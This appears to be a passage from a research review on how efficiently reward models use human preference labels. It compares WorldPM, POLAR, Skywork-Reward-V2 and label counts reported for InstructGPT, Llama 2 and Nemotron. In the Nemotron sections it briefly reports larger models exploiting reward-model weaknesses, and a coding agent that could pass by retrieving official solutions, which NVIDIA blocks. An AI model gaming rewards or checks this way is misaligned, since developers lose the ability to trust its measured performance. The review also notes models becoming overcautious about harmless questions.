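|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 76.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 78.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

For the large model, the gain from pre-training fell from 3.3 percentage points with the smallest dataset to 1.4 with the middle one and 0.3 with the largest. Pre-training improved 17 of the model's 18 scores with the smallest dataset but only 11 with the largest. The smaller model gained more than two points with the smallest dataset and a little over one with each of the others.

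The paper's headline figures are relative, so they look larger than the gains in percentage points. An increase from 60.75% to 69.30% on a coding test, for example, is given as 14.08% rather than 8.55 points. This was the large model's biggest gain. On Arena choices, its gains were 1.9, 1.8 and 0.8 points in order of dataset size. Pre-training therefore slightly improved results even on subjective preferences, although increasing the number of votes had not directly improved them.

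Pre-training helps partly by reducing errors caused by style. One of the tests, OffsetBias, pairs good answers with attractive but wrong or irrelevant ones. Without the style correction, pre-training raised the OffsetBias accuracy of the smaller model trained on HelpSteer2 from 63.8% to 82.4%. With the correction, it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 86.6%.

### How many labels the votes replaced

With pre-training, the large model averaged 81.3% using 7,000 HelpSteer2 labels. Without it, the model scored 79.6% with 100,000 labels and 82.0% with 800,000. If all these labels were equally useful, the model would have needed between 100,000 and 800,000 labels to reach 81.3% without pre-training, or roughly 14 to 114 times as many. The estimate for the smaller model falls in the same range, close to the upper end.

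However, the labels weren't equally useful. Among the pre-trained models, those trained on 7,000 HelpSteer2 labels did slightly better than those trained on 100,000 UltraFeedback labels. Trained annotators produced HelpSteer2's ratings under close quality control. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, although Wang and colleagues describe all three as human preference datasets. The prompts and answers differ too. A dataset's size is therefore a poor measure of its value for training, and the range above could be far too high.

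A proper estimate would require training on random subsets of a single dataset, with and without pre-training on the votes, and comparing how many labels the two approaches need to reach the same accuracy. Askell and colleagues varied the number of target pairs in this way, but rarely with preference labels as the target. The WorldPM experiments used each dataset at only one size.

Any saving would be in the labels a developer has to buy for a new dataset. The total number of preferences rises, since the forum votes alone number about 15 million. At a dollar each, that many labels would cost $15 million, more than the largest dataset in the comparison. The method makes sense because forum users had already voted for their own reasons.

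### Use in Qwen's own training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model leads to a better language model. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's preference data, one of which they had first pre-trained on the votes. They then used each reward model to train QwQ-32B, a language model from the same team.

On five internal tests, the version trained with the vote-based reward model scored higher each time:

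| Test | Without votes | With votes | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 | 2.3 |
| Code | 56.63 | 64.51 | 7.9 |
| Open questions | 70.32 | 71.42 | 1.1 |
| Creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 | 4.6 |
| Following instructions | 61.19 | 66.22 | 5.0 |

Three of the five gains fall within the 4% to 8% range given in the paper's abstract. On public benchmarks, the gain was two points on Arena Hard and almost nothing on AlpacaEval.

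This is better evidence than accuracy on labelled pairs, because the purpose of a reward model is to produce better answers. The gain in creative writing also suggests that votes can help with subjective qualities after further training on labels. But the researchers don't report margins of error or the number of labels in the internal dataset. The experiment shows an improvement with the same labels, but it doesn't measure how many fewer would have been enough.

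### Unsuitable sources

A developer might be able to clean up a poor source like Quora. Wang and colleagues tried this by using an existing reward model to remove pairs where it disagreed with the voters. This raised Quora's score from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench and from 66.1% to 76.1% on RMB, about level with StackExchange. The same filtering hardly improved StackExchange's scores.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on the pairs that such a filter removes. These models scored 15.8% to 20.3% on RewardBench, much worse than guessing. They take this as a sign that the removed votes express real but opposing preferences, and they argue against filtering.

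However, the experiment doesn't separate real preferences from noise. If voters had chosen at random, the filter would still remove about half of the pairs, and the vote in each removed pair would contradict the filter's preference. A model trained on the removed pairs would then learn the reverse of the filter's preferences, even though the voters had none. The remaining pairs all agree with the filter, so some of Quora's improvement may come from copying the judgement of the reward model that did the filtering.

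More labels can also make one kind of judgement worse while improving the average. Without pre-training, the large model scored 69.4% on a harmlessness test after 7,000 HelpSteer2 labels, but only 60.5% after 800,000 RLHFlow labels. The smaller model lost nearly ten points in the same comparison, and pre-training on votes did little to prevent it. Late in their training on votes, the models also became more likely to treat harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game, as harmful.

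Combining every available source doesn't solve the problem either, because a large collection can be worse than a carefully chosen one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained reward models on nearly all the popular open preference datasets, first separately and then combined, and none did as well as the model trained on the paper's own curated mixture. This doesn't show that any particular dataset lowered the score, because the datasets were not added one by one.

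### Pre-training without preferences

Pre-training a reward model may not need anyone's preferences. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained a reward model called POLAR to recognise whether the same language model had written two texts. For each opening passage, one language model wrote two continuations and a different one wrote a third. POLAR had to score the pair written by the same model higher than a pair written by different models. The researchers used 184 language models and training checkpoints, and up to 3.6 trillion tokens of text.

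The idea is that a model must notice many kinds of difference between answers to tell writers apart, and human labels can then teach it which differences matter. For these labels, company staff ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. POLAR used the best answer as a reference and learned to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst. It also needs a reference answer to score any new answer.

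Dou and colleagues conclude that POLAR dramatically reduces annotation costs, comparing its 150,000 examples with 15.1 million for WorldPM and 40 million for an earlier Skywork reward model. The comparison is misleading. Almost all of WorldPM's 15.1 million examples are forum votes, and the version they tested used about 100,000 labels. They also report elsewhere in the paper that the Skywork model learned from 80,000 pairs. By those counts, POLAR used more purpose-made labels than either model.

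Versions of POLAR with parts removed provide more useful evidence. The table shows each version's average accuracy on preference tests, and the average score that a language model trained with it got on 20 benchmarks. The language model scored 56.5 before this training.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Language model, 1.8B | Language model, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
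| Full POLAR | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| No pre-training | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| No pre-training or references | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.6 | 59.7 |

Pre-training hardly affected preference accuracy, where most of the improvement came from the reference answers. But it added roughly two to three points to the benchmark average when the reward model was used to train a language model. Accuracy on labelled pairs can therefore fail to reflect a benefit of pre-training. All these versions learned from the same 150,000 examples, so again there is no estimate of how many labels pre-training saves.

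Other researchers have looked for different substitutes for human preference labels. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a reward model that labels unlabelled text and then learns from those labels. *WildReward* (2026) uses feedback from ordinary conversations between people and chatbots, and reports results at least as good as those of conventional reward models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) freezes a model of images and text and trains only a linear score to rate real captions from the web above altered ones. It still uses one labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the model to read.

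### Other languages

If reward models transfer between topics, they might also transfer between languages, which would help where labels are scarce. Dou and colleagues provide a little evidence from their multilingual test category, where POLAR's accuracy was four percentage points lower with pre-training than without it, for both model sizes. But the published percentages fit a test of only 25 or 26 pairs, so the difference at each size is one pair.

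Their language model results are more informative. One of the benchmarks tests knowledge in 15 languages. Qwen2.5-7B, another open language model, scored 53.0 on it before training, 46.2 after training with the WorldPM reward model, between 39.6 and 46.0 with four conventional reward models, and 53.2 with the larger POLAR model. A reward model can improve a language model's average score while making it worse in other languages.

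Pre-training was probably not the reason for POLAR's advantage. With a different language model, the score on this benchmark rose from 43.6 to 49.0 with the full method, to 49.3 without pre-training, and to only 45.5 without pre-training or references. Neither POLAR nor WorldPM includes the direct test, which would train a reward model on labels in one language and count how many labels it needs in another.

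### One shared score instead of shared features

These methods have the same aim as multi-task representation learning but work differently. Chen and Wang give each task its own weights on the shared features, whereas WorldPM learns a single score from all its votes. When labels for a new dataset arrive, the developer retrains WorldPM's whole network, which has up to 72 billion parameters. The theorems about frozen features don't cover how many labels this retraining should take.

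Using a single score is a problem when sources disagree, as Movva and colleagues' datasets did about flippant jokes. The datasets' effects partly cancel out, and the model may have to unlearn whichever preference it ends up with. If each source had its own weights, datasets on both sides could help the model learn to recognise jokes. Askell and colleagues dealt with the problem by making the pre-training comparisons cruder, but separate weights would be a more direct solution.

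Retraining everything also has an advantage, because enough labels can in principle correct a bad start. The shrinking gains in WorldPM are consistent with this, since a good starting point matters less as labels accumulate. But the correction isn't guaranteed. Askell and colleagues' models trained on comparisons alone ended up worse than models with no pre-training.

A developer could test the proposal more directly, and fairly easily, by freezing WorldPM's network, fitting a small number of weights to each of several new datasets, and comparing the results with full retraining at different numbers of labels. If fitting a few weights worked about as well as full retraining, that would be evidence that the datasets share a short list of features. The existing results show only that different sources have enough in common for one to be a useful starting point for another.

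### Spreading annotation across tasks

Chen and Wang also proposed collecting more labels from some source tasks than from others. The nearest test of this idea in language models is in instruction tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns from example answers. In *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed annotation budget between kinds of task, such as translation, summarising and answering questions. Each label here is a written answer, which usually costs more than a choice between two answers.

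Their rule gives every task at least about five examples and divides the rest according to how unsure the model is. To measure this, the researchers first have the model answer all the prompts. They take the probability it assigned to each exact answer as its confidence, and average this over each task. A task with an average confidence of 0.2 gets 2.5 times as many examples as one with 0.5, if it has enough prompts.

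The minimum resembles the reserve in Chen and Wang's formula, which also keeps some labels for every task. But their formula favours source tasks relevant to a particular target, while this rule has no target and favours tasks that are difficult for the model.

Arabelly and colleagues tested the rule on Llama 2 7B with 90,000 examples from FLAN, a collection of 1,691 tasks. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

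| How the examples were chosen | 20,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.7% | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| Equally across tasks | 45.8% | 46.3% | 48.6% |
| More from uncertain tasks | 47.9% | 48.3% | 48.5% |

Training on all 90,000 examples scored 48.9%. With the new rule, 20,000 examples worked as well as 45,000 random ones. Taking equal numbers from each task was no better than random selection except at the largest sample size, so most of the new rule's advantage came from favouring uncertain tasks. An older method, which takes all its examples from the most uncertain tasks, scored 47.5% with 20,000 examples, almost as much as the new rule.

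*An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports saving 50% of the annotation cost on text-generation tasks, compared with selecting prompts at random. The method selects prompts by the model's uncertainty and by how varied the prompts are, which doesn't require knowing which task a prompt belongs to.

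On Dolly, a smaller collection with eight kinds of task, 3,000 examples chosen with the new rule gave 39.7% on MMLU, compared with 35.3% for all 13,500. This result is the basis for Arabelly and colleagues' claim that the method can cut annotation costs by up to 80%. It also means that many of the remaining examples lowered the score.

The results on a second benchmark, which tests reasoning, were less clear. With FLAN, no method was consistently best. With Dolly, even when examples were chosen at random, the model's score fell from 36.4% with 3,000 examples to 34.0% with all 13,500. No rule for dividing the budget can make up for examples that don't teach the skills being tested, and in this case labeling fewer of them would have saved money and improved the score.

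## What developers report about labels in deployed models

The clearest published counts of human preference labels date from 2022 and 2023. Newer reports describe ways to use fewer human labels, mainly AI judges, automatic checks and models that extend a small set of human labels. None of these methods gives each task its own weights on shared features, and the reports can't show how much of any reduction in human labels comes from what the tasks have in common.

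### Published counts

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for OpenAI's InstructGPT, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives them for Meta's chat model. Three recent NVIDIA reports, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describe datasets and methods instead.

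| Model | Date | Preference data for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | 33,000 prompts, with four to nine ranked answers each |
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons by Meta's annotators and about 1.5 million from public datasets |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | HelpSteer3, a subset of public arena votes, and synthetic safety data |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | The same mixture as Nemotron 3 Nano |
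| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | No number of human labels in the account of chat training |

The first two rows use different units. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so OpenAI's 33,000 prompts produced between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But comparisons from the same ranking contain overlapping information. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so one ranking contains at most 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could contain. When Ouyang and colleagues treated the comparisons as independent examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

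Meta collected more comparisons than even the upper estimate for OpenAI. At a dollar each, Meta's comparisons would have cost about $1.4 million. Its annotators worked in weekly batches because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the language model starts producing new kinds of answers. Some of the labels went towards keeping up with the model as it changed. Touvron and colleagues also found that accuracy was still rising as they added labels.

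NVIDIA's mixture includes some votes from the public arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. Developers can reuse these votes cheaply, but with so few per user they have little chance of estimating personal weights. NVIDIA also used the same mixture for more than one model, which saves labels without changing the reward model's design.

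### Sharing between labellers and between goals

InstructGPT provides some evidence that labels transfer between people. Ouyang and colleagues divided the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI had hired into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on the groups used in training.

A single pooled score was therefore only about three percentage points less accurate for new people. OpenAI had screened the contractors partly on how well they identified harmful answers, so their judgements may have varied less than the public's. The experiment also didn't test personal weights, which might have improved accuracy for both groups.

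Meta found it harder to use one score for two goals. Because helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, Touvron and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each. On Meta's helpfulness labels, the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. On Meta's safety labels, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

The two models still shared some of their data. Helpfulness data made up 10% of the safety model's training mixture, which particularly improved its accuracy when both answers were safe. Meta also kept the public datasets in the mixture because it saw no sign that they made the reward models worse. Sharing data this way is a form of multi-task learning, but each goal had its own complete network instead of a few weights on shared features.

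### Judgements based on written principles

A developer can replace some human preference labels by giving a language model a written principle and two answers, and asking which answer follows the principle better. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants them to behave. The document describes intended behaviour rather than training data, so it doesn't show how many human labels it has replaced.

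*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes NVIDIA's generative reward model, a language model that reads a conversation, two answers and, optionally, one or more principles. It scores and ranks the answers on each principle, then combines the results into an overall judgement. Without principles, it judges general helpfulness and quality. After each round of training, NVIDIA looks for weaknesses in the chat model and can target them with new principles, without retraining the reward model.

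Principles can partly replace task weights. To favour concise answers, a developer writes a sentence instead of collecting labels to estimate a weight. But this requires people to put their preferences into words. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which proposes personal weights on shared features, points out that its method avoids this requirement because people only have to rank answers.

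NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano partly on human preferences. Better reward models may need more training data. When NVIDIA found that larger language models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, it increased both the reward model's size and its training data.

### Automatic checks in mathematics and code

People don't have to compare answers that a program can test. For software engineering, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a model that works on a code repository for up to 200 turns and then submits a change. A program runs hidden tests and gives a reward of one if the change passes and zero if it fails. For competitive programming, NVIDIA removed problems that the model solved in all eight attempts. Training on the remaining 3,500 raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, by 2.4 points.

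These checks still take work to prepare. The programming problems come from competition websites and need good test cases. In the software tasks, a model could pass by finding the official solution in the repository's history, so NVIDIA deletes all later changes from the copy the model works on and blocks commands that could download them.

A test also covers only part of what people care about. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* notes that judging a model by its final result can reward a bad way of working or penalise a good one. NVIDIA added penalties for badly formed reasoning and commands. It still used RLHF for chat, and also included it when training the model to follow instructions and avoid factual errors, partly to preserve the quality of its answers.

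### Human labels extended by models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* starts with a small set of human-checked pairs and uses models to process a much larger collection. Its first stage repeats the following steps eight times:

1. Annotators check a set of answer pairs, using search engines and language models to verify facts and code.
2. The researchers train a reward model and find the human-checked pairs that it gets wrong or is unsure about. They then retrieve similar pairs that nobody has checked.
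3. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

In the second stage, reward models and language models check tens of millions of other pairs without human help. The final training set has 26 million pairs, and the paper reports that fewer than 500,000 went through full human verification. That is at least 52 training pairs for each human-verified one. The ratio could be higher, because the paper also reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, which comes to only 80,000 to 120,000, and doesn't explain the difference.

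This ratio doesn't measure how many human labels the method saved. The pairs came from public datasets that already contained preferences, mostly on AI-written text, so the models were checking and correcting existing labels. A better measure would be the number of human labels needed to match the final reward model without help from other models, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

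In tests of a single round, human checking of new pairs raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering them with language models alone raised it by 0.1. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples improved on their unaided labels by 0.9 points. The researchers say their success "relies heavily on human annotation" and that fully automatic curation did not give satisfactory results.

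The gain also depended on what annotators were given. Their labels raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they had a description of the desired qualities, and by 3.2 points when they had the full set of guidelines and tools. The three groups of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the smallest gain may be chance, but the largest is too large to be. Putting more work into each label can therefore be better than collecting more labels.

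This approach is less suitable for personal preferences. Annotators followed a written guideline for each pair instead of their own taste, which the researchers acknowledge may miss minority preferences. In early experiments, they also found that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences learned to rely on superficial cues such as formatting. They avoided this by keeping conflicting preferences apart, not by using separate task weights. They describe these findings as under-studied.

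### Personal or task weights in deployed models

A search of one preprint archive found research proposals for using per-user or per-task weights on shared reward features, such as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, but no developer reporting that it does this in a deployed model. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses the method, because companies don't publish everything they do.

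In PReF's study with volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues had no way to fine-tune GPT-4o, so the volunteers' weights never changed the deployed model itself.

### Pre-training already provides shared features

All of these models learn preferences starting from a language model that was first trained to predict text on a wide range of subjects, by many writers and in many styles. To predict this text well, the language model has to represent properties such as topic, tone and whether a piece of code makes sense. Its embedding is therefore a representation learned from many tasks, and every later reward model can use it.

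Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model on a six-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on example answers. Touvron and colleagues started their reward models from versions of the chat model so that the reward models would have the same information. They warned that a reward model that had less information than the model it was scoring might give higher scores to made-up facts.

Some developers add another stage of shared learning. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, Anthropic trained all its 2022 reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on crowdworkers' labels. Qwen's developers have also used forum votes to pre-train a reward model.

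The claim that a shared representation saves labels can therefore mean two things. The broad claim is that starting from a pre-trained network takes fewer labels than starting from random weights, and every developer discussed here relies on this. The narrower claim, made in the proposal for multi-task learning of preferences, is that features learned from source tasks reduce the number of labels further, which evidence for the broad claim doesn't establish.

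LoRe and the variant by Eldagla and colleagues both start from a reward model already trained on preference labels, so LoRe's nine labels per new person don't include the labels used to train that model.

### Several changes at once

A drop in the number of labels between two products would not be enough to identify the cause, because several parts of training can change at once. NVIDIA's work on the chat part of Nemotron 3 Ultra included a larger reward model, more data to train it, written principles and repeated rounds of RLHF. NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialised models and used their feedback to train the final one.

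*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports scores after each main stage. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the model scored 62.3 after learning from examples, 78.4 after reinforcement learning and 81.7 after two rounds of learning from specialised models. But the reinforcement learning stage alone covered mathematics, code, safety, chat and many other tasks. The scores measure how much each stage improved performance, but they don't measure how many human labels the model would have needed without that stage.

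### How to isolate the effect of shared features

To find out what shared features contribute, researchers would have to keep the starting network the same. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) do this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, though they study how much labeling a developer can save by choosing which answers to compare. Their four training methods all start from the same nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model, and use about the same number of parameters.

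The standard method collects all its labels on answers from the original model. The most efficient method updates the model after every 64 choices and uses the reward model's uncertainty to select answers for comparison. It needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the standard method with 200,000. Pre-training can't explain this tenfold difference, because both methods had the same starting point.

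The labels and the evaluations of the results both came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the saving could be different with real people. The 1,000-fold saving that Asghari and colleagues project for a million labels is an extrapolation. The design is still a useful template for testing shared features.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) gives LoRe, PReF, VPL and PAL the same frozen embeddings and about 2.8 million parameters each. Its own method, which uses a profile of the user's content and no preference labels, roughly matched VPL, the best of the four. The test measured how much the selected texts overlapped with reference texts, so it doesn't show how well each method predicts people's choices. To measure a saving in labels, researchers would also have to vary how many labels each person gives.

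A direct test would use the same network, answer pairs, people and tuning effort to compare four reward models:

- a separate model for each new person
- a pooled model
- the pooled model with a penalised adjustment to all d weights, the baseline missing from the LoRe and PReF papers
- the pooled model with personal weights on k shared features

Researchers would train each model on several random samples of 5, 10, 25, 50 and more labels from every new person, then compare how many labels each model needs to reach the same held-out accuracy. The difference between the last two models would show how many labels the shared features save, and the researchers would report the source labels alongside it. To test whether the difference matters in use, they would train a language model with each reward model and ask the same people to judge its answers.

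Separating this saving from the effect of pre-training requires a second network with less pre-training. The table uses invented numbers to show why. Each cell gives the number of labels a new person would have to provide to reach the same accuracy.

| Starting network | No shared features | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Little pre-training | 2,000 | 200 |
| Full pre-training | 300 | 150 |

The number of labels falls by a factor of about 13 from the top-left cell to the bottom-right. Shared features reduce it tenfold on the weaker network but only twofold on the stronger one, because full pre-training already removes much of the need for labels. The twofold reduction is the relevant one for a developer who already has the stronger network. Even an exact label count for a single deployed model could fill in only one of the four cells.
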